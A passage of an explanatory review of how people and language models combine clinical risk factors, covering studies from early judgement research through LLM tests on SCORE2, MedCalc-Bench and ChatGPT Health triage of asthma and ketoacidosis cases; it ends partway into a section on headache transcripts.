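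Later experiments found that the weight people give a cue can depend on the other cues. In Birnbaum (1976), people made predictions from cues of varying reliability, and each cue had less influence when there were more cues or when the other cue was more reliable. Neither adding nor averaging with fixed weights can account for both effects. In *Multiattribute judgment* (Birnbaum, 2021), participants judged whether they would accept a new COVID-19 vaccine given its price, risks and effectiveness. The best-fitting model was an average with extra weight on whichever attribute was worst, which is partway towards the strongest-factor rule.

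If people average the evidence, irrelevant details should also weaken their judgements. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) found this in people's predictions about strangers and named it the dilution effect. Shanteau had shown it with beads in 1975. He told participants that one box held 70% white beads and another held 70% red, then asked them to judge which box a sample came from. After two white beads, the probability that the sample came from the mostly white box is 84.5%, but the average answer was 69.3%. The next two beads were one white and one red, which cancel out, but the average answer fell to 64.0%. Another white and red pair lowered it to 60.6%.

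The cause is harder to identify with written descriptions. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the extra details in the 1981 study made the person seem less typical of the category used for the prediction. Details typical of the category could strengthen a prediction instead. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the ordinary assumption in conversation that whatever someone tells us is relevant. A nurse who hears that a breathless caller has just repainted her kitchen might reasonably wonder whether the paint explains the breathlessness.

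When an added detail lowers an estimate, the second judgement may be too low or the first may have been too high. Most experiments examined only the direction of the change, which doesn't show which judgement was wrong. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* had participants give likelihood ratios for simple perceptual stimuli, so that each answer could be compared with a correct value.

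### Too little revision in the laboratory, too much risk in the clinic

People who revise a probability in the right direction may still revise it too little. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, called this conservatism. In his best-known example, a bag of poker chips like Lopes's is equally likely to be mostly red or mostly blue, and twelve draws give eight red chips and four blue. The probability that the bag is mostly red is then 97%, but most people say 70% to 80%. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as they should after one.

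Lopes's students gave similarly cautious answers when they judged whether a machine was making 75% large parts or 75% small parts. Samples of ten with 6, 7, 8 and 9 large parts got average ratings of 0.67, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.91, on a scale where 1 meant certainty that the machine was making parts too large. With equal starting odds, the correct probabilities are 0.90, 0.988, 0.999 and nearly 1. The ratings are close to the share of large parts in each sample, and Lopes suspects that the students started from that share and barely adjusted it.

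She lists three possible causes of conservatism. People may underestimate the strength of each piece of evidence, they may judge each piece well but combine the pieces poorly, or they may avoid the ends of the scale. She considers poor combination the most important, citing an experiment by Eils, Seaver and Edwards (1977). They asked one group for their total certainty after several samples and another for their average certainty per sample. After the experimenters did the multiplication, the averages led to more accurate odds than the totals. The participants had apparently understood the evidence but needed help combining it. The strength of the evidence also matters, since Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people were less conservative when each piece of evidence was weaker.

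In Lopes's main result, only 25% of revisions went in the right direction when the second sample favoured the same conclusion as the first but more weakly, compared with 92% when the weaker sample came first. Her explanation is that people take facts one at a time and move their current estimate towards the value of the newest fact, which produces an average even though nobody calculates one. Errors were worse when the samples conflicted. Students who saw one large part in ten and then eight in ten ended at 59%, slightly in favour of large parts. The correct probability was 10%, because the two samples together contain nine large parts and eleven small ones.

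Doctors' estimates tend to err the other way. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners, who overestimated the probability of disease both before and after a test. Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds* reports two examples. For a 35-year-old smoker with a positive chest X-ray, the typical estimate of the probability of pneumonia was 95%, but the evidence supports at most 65%. For a healthy 45-year-old with a positive mammogram, the typical estimate for breast cancer was 50%, but the true probability is below 10%. Expressed as odds, both estimates were at least nine times too high.

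These results are compatible with conservatism. In laboratory experiments, participants are given the base rate and the strength of the evidence and only have to combine them, whereas doctors have to recall both. The practitioners' estimates were already too high before the test, so a doctor could combine the evidence correctly and still reach an estimate that is far too high. Similarly, a language model that overestimates the risk of a case may have combined the factors correctly but started from an estimate that was too high.

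### Formulas against clinical judgement

In a 1954 book, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl describes a meta-analysis of 136 later studies and says that "not more than 5 percent" favoured the clinicians. Grove and colleagues (2000), who did the meta-analysis, reported results slightly more favourable to clinicians. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but the two methods did about equally well in many of the studies.

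*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) shows where experts lose accuracy. Goldberg used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had used eleven scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Clinicians traditionally believed that this task depended on patterns among the scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the psychologist's judgements, then tested how accurately the sum classified the patients.

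| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average judgement of all 29 | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Three scores added, two subtracted, equal weights | 0.44 |
| Best-fitting weighted sum | 0.46 |

The formula fitted to a psychologist knows nothing that the psychologist did not, and it ignores all patterns, but it does slightly better. Goldberg explains this with an equation for a judge's accuracy:

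accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

G, the agreement between the judge's formula and the best one, averaged 0.68. Rₑ, how well the best formula predicts the diagnosis, averaged 0.46. Rₛ, how well the judge's formula predicts the judge's own judgements, averaged 0.77. C, how well the judge's departures from that formula capture real patterns that a weighted sum misses, averaged 0.08. If the psychologists had followed their own formulas perfectly, their accuracy would have been G·Rₑ, or 0.31. Inconsistency lowered this by about 0.07, and the real patterns they noticed raised it by about 0.05. Averaging all 29 judgements removes much of the inconsistency, which is why the average beats the typical psychologist.

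The simple sum in the table weights every factor equally, and it does almost as well as the best-fitting sum. Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that this is common, and that even formulas without optimal weights can beat clinical intuition. One of his examples predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that, in one set of data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued.

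Equal weights work because predictions are not very sensitive to the weights once the direction of each factor is right. Suppose the ideal formula combines two factors, measured on a standard scale, and gives one twice the weight of the other. An equal-weight sum correlates 0.95 with the ideal one if the factors are unrelated, and 0.98 if the factors correlate 0.5 with each other.

Meehl himself gave the standard defence of clinicians. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning will predict that he won't. Goldberg's data provide no test of this argument, because his psychologists saw only the scores that went into the formulas. Doctors at the bedside see more, and in the few studies that directly compared diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement, the rules rarely did better.

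How much a clinician gains by overruling a formula for decisive facts depends on how often they also overrule it for ordinary patients. Suppose a formula is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and ten of its errors involve a decisive fact that it omits. A clinician who overrules it only for those ten gets 810 right. If the clinician also overrules it for 100 ordinary patients, and is right about 60 of them where the formula would have been right about 80, the total drops to 790. With these invented figures, 50 unnecessary corrections would cancel the benefit of the ten good ones. The argument for overruling a formula is sound for facts as clear as a broken leg, but much weaker for a general feeling that this patient is different. Known decisive facts can also be built into the rule, as when SCORE2 excludes people with existing cardiovascular disease.

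## Tests in which models calculate a known score

When a patient's risk score has one correct value, researchers can check a language model's answer against it. They can also check the model's intermediate steps to see whether a wrong answer comes from an error in reading the case, recalling the formula or doing the arithmetic.

### Eleven models and SCORE2

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on SCORE2, the European equation for ten-year cardiovascular risk. A senior cardiologist wrote 30 short cases in Portuguese, in the style of outpatient notes, and translated them into English. Each model answered every case once in each language, for 60 answers per model.

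For each vignette, the model listed the patient's risk factors, estimated the ten-year risk if SCORE2 applied, and then put the patient in one of three risk categories (low-to-moderate, high or very high). SCORE2 applied to 20 of the vignettes. The other ten described people with conditions such as diabetes or existing artery disease, whose category comes directly from the guideline. The prompt did not include the equation, the category thresholds or the rules for exceptions, so the models had to have learned them in training. Three other cardiologists agreed on the correct answers.

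The models rarely made mistakes when identifying standard risk factors in a case, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. Their F1 scores for these factors were between 0.97 and 0.99. F1 combines the share of reported factors that are correct with the share of actual factors that the model reported, and a perfect score is 1. The models did much worse on some extra details, such as a family history of early heart disease, but SCORE2 doesn't use those.

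For the final category, the researchers measured agreement with the cardiologists by weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The weights used here penalize an error of two categories four times as much as an error of one. Kappa is more informative than plain accuracy because 13 of the 30 patients were at high risk. A program that always answered "high" would be right 43% of the time but have a kappa of 0. GPT-5 Nano was right only 42% of the time, but its kappa was 0.40 because its answers tended to rise and fall with the real risk.

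| Model | Kappa, all cases | Category too low | Category too high | Kappa, SCORE2 cases | Kappa after recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 25% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 34% | 4% | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 35% | 3% | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.61 | 10% | 27% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 23% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.57 | 30% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.90 |
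| DeepSeek V3 | 0.56 | 30% | 18% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 40% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Grok-3 | 0.45 | 37% | 10% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | 37% | 3% | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.40 | 47% | 7% | 0.15 | 0.87 |

The last two columns cover only the 20 vignettes where SCORE2 applied. For the recalculation, the researchers entered the values each model had extracted into a spreadsheet with the equation and the thresholds. The recalculated results agreed closely with the cardiologists' answers for every model, including those whose own answers had been little better than chance. Nearly all the errors on these cases therefore arose after the model had read the facts correctly.

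Some of them arose at the very last step, when the model turned its percentage into a category. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 gave a percentage in all 40 of their answers to the SCORE2 cases, and chose a category that contradicted it in 10, 9 and 13 of them. These contradictions cannot come from a failure to combine risk factors, because the model had already produced its combined estimate. The study's lowest figure for consistency, 37.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is harder to interpret. It means that 15 of 40 answers were consistent, but the model gave a usable percentage in only 18, so many of the apparent contradictions may be missing numbers. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly treated 55% of the eligible cases as exceptions to SCORE2.)

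The models' percentages were off by 1.2 to 3.2 points on average, too large an error to show whether a model had accounted for SCORE2's fairly small interaction between age and smoking.

Ten of the eleven models put patients in too low a risk category more often than too high a one. The strongest-factor rule and averaging would both produce this pattern, but so could combining the factors perfectly with the wrong version of the equation. The correct version was the one for moderate-risk countries, which include Portugal. It uses the constants −0.1565 and 0.8009 for men, and gives the 50-year-old smoker from the SCORE2 paper a risk of 7.6%. The version for low-risk countries gives him 5.9%, and this difference of 1.7 percentage points is typical of the models' errors. Ferreira Santos and colleagues say that their study cannot determine the cause of the underestimation. They did not add or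 remove one risk factor at a time, which would have shown whether the estimates responded to each one.

Eight physicians also classified the Portuguese vignettes. Their individual kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and their pooled kappa was 0.52. In the paper's table, eight of the models have a kappa at least as high as the pooled one, although the text gives the number as five. The confidence intervals are wide (0.28 to 0.67 for the physicians, 0.44 to 0.84 for GPT-4o), so the study does not show that any model was better than a typical physician. Six of the models sometimes erred by two categories, which no physician did. All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

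### MedCalc-Bench and the cost of a forgotten formula

MedCalc-Bench, a set of test questions published in 2024, covers 55 medical calculators, including CURB-65 and estimates of kidney function. Each question gives a patient note and asks for a named score. Answers for points-based scores must match the correct value exactly, and answers for equations must be within 5% of it. Models did badly on the test for a long time. On a public leaderboard, the best models without tools or special training got only 34.8% of the questions right.

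Many of the official answers were wrong, however. The benchmark's creators used GPT-3.5 to match patients to calculators and GPT-4 to extract the facts, then ran scripts to calculate the scores. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) recalculated the answers with newer models and estimated that at least 27% of the test questions had a wrong answer or could not be answered. One question asked for a correction that applies only to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. Physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed answers and agreed with the original in only 10. Four leading models of February 2026, which could search the web and run code, scored between 62.5% and 69.4% when graded on the original answers and 16 to 23 points higher on the corrected ones.

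In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) checked the benchmark's calculators against their clinical sources and found more than 20 errors. In the calculator for the Charlson index, which adds up a patient's chronic diseases, liver disease never earned any points because its name was misspelled in the code. The benchmark could mark a model wrong for correctly counting the disease.

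He then added each calculator's formula or points table to the prompt. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%, and that of GLM-4.7 rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 questions. GLM-4.6V may have run some of its calculations in Python before it was given the formulas, which would explain its higher starting point. Detailed instructions for working through the problem added only another half a percentage point for GLM-4.6V, so nearly all of its improvement came from the formula or points table.

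GLM-4.6V still got 198 questions wrong when it had the formula and the instructions. GPT-5.2-Thinking, which could also use search and other tools, solved 140 of these. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates from this that GPT-5.2-Thinking would score about 95% to 97% on the whole test, assuming it would also solve every question that GLM-4.6V had solved. He did not check this assumption. Even so, the early scores on MedCalc-Bench are poor evidence that models cannot combine risk factors, because most of the lost points came from failing to recall a formula that a doctor would look up.

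### Where the points are lost

A model can also reach the correct total despite making mistakes. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty questions from MedCalc-Bench and had a language model separately judge the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the result in each remaining answer. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.7% when only the final answer counted and 43.6% when every step had to be right. Some of this drop comes from a stricter rounding limit, which can be as tight as 0.005 instead of 5%.

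Wang and colleagues also counted each type of error made by Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. One answer can contain several errors. The model reasoned step by step without help in one condition, and in the other a program retrieved the formula and ran the calculation as code.

| Type of error | Without help | With formula and code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 74 |
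| Missing variable | 308 | 131 |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 223 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 237 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 83 |
| Adjustment for sex, age or similar | 148 | 43 |
| Rounding | 11 | 22 |

The formula and the code removed about four fifths of the errors in formulas and arithmetic, but only about a quarter of the errors in reading the note or judging what a finding meant. A typical misjudgement is counting a trace of fluid in the abdomen as none.

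Such misjudgements matter most for points scores, where the arithmetic is simple and the hard part is deciding whether each item applies. With the retrieved formula and code, GPT-4o got 64% of the equations and 51% of the points scores right. With a single worked example in the prompt, it got 54% of the equations and 62% of the points scores right. Unlike the formula alone, the example showed the model how to turn a patient's notes into points.

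### Adding points on real patient records

In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) used de-identified patient records from a heart centre in Berlin to test GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on three risk scores. CHA₂DS₂-VASc and HAS-BLED are points scores for the risk of stroke and bleeding, respectively, in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The researchers calculated both for 179 patients. EuroSCORE II uses a logistic regression equation to estimate the risk of dying after heart surgery, and they calculated it for 76 patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve.

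The models reported every item as well as the final score, so the researchers could check whether the score followed from the items. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, it did in more than 97% of each model's answers. For EuroSCORE II, five of the six models calculated the score correctly from their own items in at most 16% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, but many of its scores did not follow from its items either.

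These models could therefore add up risk factors reliably when calculating a score that required it. This does not show that they do so when they judge a case without a score, but it makes a general inability to add up risks an unlikely explanation for their errors on the equation. The direction of the errors also counts against that explanation, because most of the models overestimated EuroSCORE II, whereas a model that averaged the factors or used only the strongest would tend to underestimate it.

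Many of the models' other mistakes came from using the everyday meaning of a term. HAS-BLED gives a point for hypertension only if systolic pressure is above 160, but the models often gave it to patients with diagnosed hypertension whose blood pressure was well controlled.

### Leaving the calculation to a program

The recalculation of SCORE2 suggests a remedy in which the model reads the notes and ordinary software calculates the score. Roeschl and colleagues built such a system. Specialists wrote detailed instructions for extracting each item, the model filled in the values, and a program calculated the score. The researchers compared the resulting risk categories with those of cardiologists who had reviewed the records. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

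| Source of the score | Average alpha |
|---|---|
| Model reads and program calculates, with specialists' instructions | 0.78 |
| Model reads and program calculates, with passages from the medical literature | 0.39 |
| Model alone | 0.32 |
| Treating physicians' recorded scores | 0.31 |

The same kind of program did the calculation in the first two rows, so the gap between them comes mainly from how well the models extracted the items. Reading the case was a large part of the problem with real discharge letters and scan reports, unlike with the short vignettes in the SCORE2 study. The physicians' figure comes from scores they had recorded during routine care, some of which may have been out of date, so it does not measure how well they would do if asked to calculate the scores carefully.

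A language model can also write the calculators. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a program for each of the 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench. The programs it wrote from memory correctly answered 74.5% of test questions, even with perfect inputs. When it could look up the rules and correct its code against a few examples, this rose to 94.9%. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to extract the inputs from each note. The whole system got 86.7% of the corrected questions right, compared with 69.5% for a Qwen3-8B trained to answer directly.

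Of the 146 remaining errors, 80 came from extraction and 66 from the programs. One program searched a drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone" and mistook the second drug for the first. A more typical medical error concerned a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure. He was taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, but the extraction model did not infer that he had high cholesterol. The HEART score, which assesses chest pain, gives one point for one or two such risk factors and two points for three or more, so the missing third factor lowered his score from 5 to 4, although the program had combined the recorded factors correctly.

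Missing one input becomes more likely as a score requires more of them. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-Pro*, extended MedCalc-Bench to 77 calculators, with some cases that need several calculators at once or use one score as an input to another. Their own system, in which a program again does the calculation, did worse on calculators with more inputs:

| Inputs required | Inputs extracted correctly | Final score correct |
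|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 65% | 69% |
| 4 to 7 | 48% | 54% |
| More than 7 | 36% | 43% |

The steep fall in the last column comes from extraction, since a program combined the inputs. If a model had answered directly, the same fall would look like evidence that it struggles to combine many risk factors. Even a model that independently got each input right 90% of the time would have all three inputs right in 73% of cases, but all seven in only 48%.

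### Weights learned from patients

All these tests use an existing score as the right answer. A model trained on real patients' outcomes can instead be judged by how well it predicts such outcomes. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained and evaluated Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B this way in *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*, using a method they call LLMSurvival.

Many patients leave a study before they have the outcome being studied, so nobody knows when, or whether, they would have had it. Training the models on pairs of patients avoided this problem. If one patient died after five days and another was still alive when follow-up ended after eight, the first certainly died earlier, so the pair can be used. The model reads both descriptions and learns to pick the patient who has the outcome first. To score a new patient, it compares them with 50 patients from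 the training data. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the new patient as the one at higher risk.

The first test was to predict deaths among 9,928 patients in intensive care. The second was to predict fractures among 11,522 people aged 50 or over who had had a bone scan. The table gives the C-index for patients held back from training, using the Llama version of LLMSurvival. SAPS-II is the established score for the first task and FRAX for the second, and Cox regression is the standard statistical method for this kind of data.

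| Method | Deaths in intensive care | Fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Established score | 0.746 (SAPS-II) | 0.660 (FRAX) |
| Cox regression | 0.753 | 0.737 |
| LLMSurvival | 0.776 | 0.742 |

For fractures, Cox regression on the same data does nearly as well as the language model, so almost all of the advantage over FRAX comes from fitting the weights to local patients. The language model's advantage over Cox regression is larger in intensive care, where Qwen did slightly better still, at 0.784, and a neural network designed for survival data scored 0.770. Both the network and the language model may do better because they can represent interactions that plain Cox regression leaves out, but the researchers did not test this. The differences are small compared with their confidence intervals. LLMSurvival ranks patients but does not output a probability, so its calibration is unknown.

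Models can also help write new scores. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), GPT-5 proposes yes-or-no rules, such as a threshold for a blood test or a change over time. A program checks each rule against patient data and discards those that predict poorly or duplicate another. GPT-5 then assembles a short checklist that gives one point per rule, and the program tests the checklist and chooses the cut-off.

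Across eight prediction tasks, the checklists had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.71, close to the 0.72 of logistic regression with freely chosen weights. This fits Dawes's finding that equal weights lose little accuracy. When the language model wrote the checklists without checking them against patient data, the average fell to 0.59, not far above guessing. The model could suggest plausible risk factors, but it needed the data to identify which of them together predicted the outcome.

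One of the checklists identifies people with cystic fibrosis who are at high risk of dying. It gives one point each for lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value, at or below 30%, a fall of at least 15% from the patient's best in five years, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. A patient at 30% gets the first two points, so very poor lung function is enough by itself, while a patient at 45% needs one more warning sign. Like NEWS2, the checklist adds up moderate signs but also lets one extreme value trigger action.

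## Triage and risk judgements on whole cases

People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot don't name a risk score, and often no score exists for their problem. The model has to work out which facts matter and how worrying they are together. Researchers test this with short case descriptions whose correct answers doctors have agreed on in advance. Most of these tests are about triage, the decision about how soon someone needs care. Undertriage means recommending less urgent care than the case requires, and overtriage means recommending more urgent care than it requires.

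### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked it 960 questions for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. They then presented each of the 60 vignettes in 16 conditions, covering all combinations of four factors: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious.

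ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each vignette. Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer, which three physicians chose using clinical guidelines.

| Correct answer | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

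ChatGPT Health wrongly told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies. All 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

| Undertriaged responses | Symptoms only | With measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
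| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The researchers also tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health undertriaged none of these 128 responses.

### The asthma attack, sign by sign

The asthma patient is a 36-year-old man. No single sign in his case looks extreme.

| Sign | What it suggests during an asthma attack |
|---|---|
| Wheezing | Narrowed airways, as in almost any attack |
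| Four uses of a rescue inhaler without relief | The usual treatment is failing |
| Oxygen saturation of 93–94% | Slightly low, worth 1 or 2 points on NEWS2 |
| Peak flow, his fastest outward breath, at 62% | A moderate attack |
| Carbon dioxide pressure of 46 | His breathing may be starting to fail |
| Speaking in full sentences | Reassuring, because people in a severe attack usually can't |

The carbon dioxide reading of 46 mmHg is just above the normal arterial range of about 35 to 45, but it means more in this patient than it would in most people. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which clears carbon dioxide and should push the reading below normal. A raised value suggests that he is tiring. The reading and the asthma attack therefore interact, in the sense used earlier.

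ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then discounted it, saying that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Proof is too high a standard, because a patient should go to the emergency department when respiratory failure is a serious possibility. The second reason is legitimate, but ChatGPT Health gave it too much weight.

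A hypothetical case shows how much a reassuring fact should lower a risk estimate. Suppose the risk starts at 5%, three warning signs each have a likelihood ratio of 3, and one reassuring fact, that the patient can speak in full sentences, has a ratio of 1/3. The reassuring fact cancels one warning sign and leaves the other two, so the risk is 32%. Averaging the four log likelihood ratios instead of adding them would give 8%.

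This looks like what ChatGPT Health did, but a model's explanation is not always a reliable account of how it reached its answer. The carbon dioxide reading also can't explain most of the errors, because the model still undertriaged in 15 of 16 responses when it was given only the symptoms and no reading.

### Ketoacidosis as a conjunction rule

The other emergency patient is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who is thirsty, slightly nauseous and urinating a lot. His blood glucose is 320 mg/dL, and his blood is slightly too acidic and contains ketones (acids the body makes when it burns fat).

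Diabetic ketoacidosis requires ketones, acidic blood, and either diabetes or high glucose. Each can have a less urgent explanation on its own. Many people with diabetes correct a high glucose reading at home, and fasting produces ketones in healthy people. Together, the three conditions mean that the body has too little insulin to use its glucose and is burning fat instead, which makes acid build up. The excess glucose also draws water out through the urine. This can become life-threatening within hours, so a patient who meets all three conditions needs emergency care even if he feels fairly well.

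In the five wrong responses, the model had usually recognised the combination, but it called the condition "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis and recommended care outside hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it confused ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar. The explanations also describe the patient's normal potassium and creatinine as "reassuring". All five errors came from the version with test results, which confirmed the emergency but included these normal values. This is only weak evidence, because the test used one scenario with 16 responses in each version.

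The test results are also borderline. Commonly used criteria require ketones of at least 3.0 mmol/L and either a pH below 7.3 or a bicarbonate below 18 mmol/L. The patient's ketones are 2.8, his pH is 7.31 and his bicarbonate is 18. Like the 64-year-old who scored 0 on CURB-65, he narrowly misses every cut-off, but the physicians were surely right to want him in hospital.

### Several explanations for the same errors

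The researchers crossed race, sex, access to care and a misleading remark, but they did not vary the number of warning signs. The versions with measurements added alarming and reassuring facts at the same time. A failure to combine the signs is therefore only one possible explanation.

Ramaswamy and colleagues think ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but misses those that depend on how an illness is progressing. Its perfect result on textbook emergencies fits this view, but it also fits the strongest-factor rule, because a single sign such as sudden weakness on one side of the body is enough to send someone to hospital. Alternatively, the model may have combined the asthma signs correctly but set too high a threshold for recommending emergency care. ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, and a larger one might have done better. The prompt also required a single letter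 from A to D and a confidence figure, and did not allow clarifying questions.

### The same emergencies in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of that prompt in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They first wrote 17 cases, including an asthma attack, and gave them to five models. When the models had to answer the asthma case with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 answers, GPT-5.2 in 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 6. In free text, all three recommended emergency care in all 25 answers. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

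The researchers then gave the original 60 vignettes to six models, keeping the facts the same but changing the wording, the answer format or both. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency department for the four emergency vignettes. Two language models classified the free-text answers, and where they disagreed, the table gives both counts.

| Vignette | Original format | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter only |
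|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with tests | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Undertriage overall | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Free text removed the errors in the first study but tripled them in the second. Much of the difference comes from converting the free-text answers to letters on the triage scale. In the researchers' own asthma case, the free-text answers plainly recommended emergency care. On the original ketoacidosis vignette without tests, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or he couldn't check them. The four-level scale has no option for "today", and the two models that classified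 the answers had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text answer that counted as undertriage was recorded that way. Models that had to pick a letter couldn't give conditional advice, and on this vignette they always picked the emergency department.

The cases also differed. For example, the first study's ketoacidosis patient was much sicker than the original one. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, some of the difference may reflect a real change in their advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a change in advice from a change in scoring.

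A follow-up with smaller open models, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), found that multiple choice helped some models and hurt another. Under both formats, internal signals for medical concepts were active while the models read the case, but they were inactive when the models produced the answer letter. This suggests that the format affects the step from reading a case to answering. If so, a wrong letter is weak evidence that a model misread the signs.

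The two asthma rows offer the most useful comparison for judging whether the models combine signs. In the original format, adding the measurements raised emergency recommendations from 4 of 12 to 12 of 12, and the increase was similar in the other formats. The models clearly responded to the extra evidence, but because the measurements were added together, they could have combined all of them or reacted to the carbon dioxide reading alone.

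The correct answer for the asthma patient is disputed. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers without seeing the scores thought same-day care was appropriate for the version with symptoms only. Excluding that vignette reduces ChatGPT Health's undertriage in the original study from 33 of 64 responses to 18 of 48, and excluding both asthma vignettes reduces it to 5 of 32.

A friend's misleading reassurance had a large effect on one model. Given only the ketoacidosis patient's symptoms, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient to the emergency department in 8 of 8 responses. When the message also included the friend's remark, Claude sent the patient there in 1 of 8. GPT-5.2 did so every time, with or without the remark. A friend's opinion is very weak evidence, but Claude gave it more weight than everything else in the message.

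### Emergencies with some of the facts missing

*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) came closer to varying the number of signs. The researchers generated conversations between a doctor and patients with 33 types of headache or facial pain. Each full history covered 40 clinical features, but the researchers randomly left out some questions, so each transcript contained between 20% and 100% of the questions. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini then suggested diagnoses, tests and a level of urgency.

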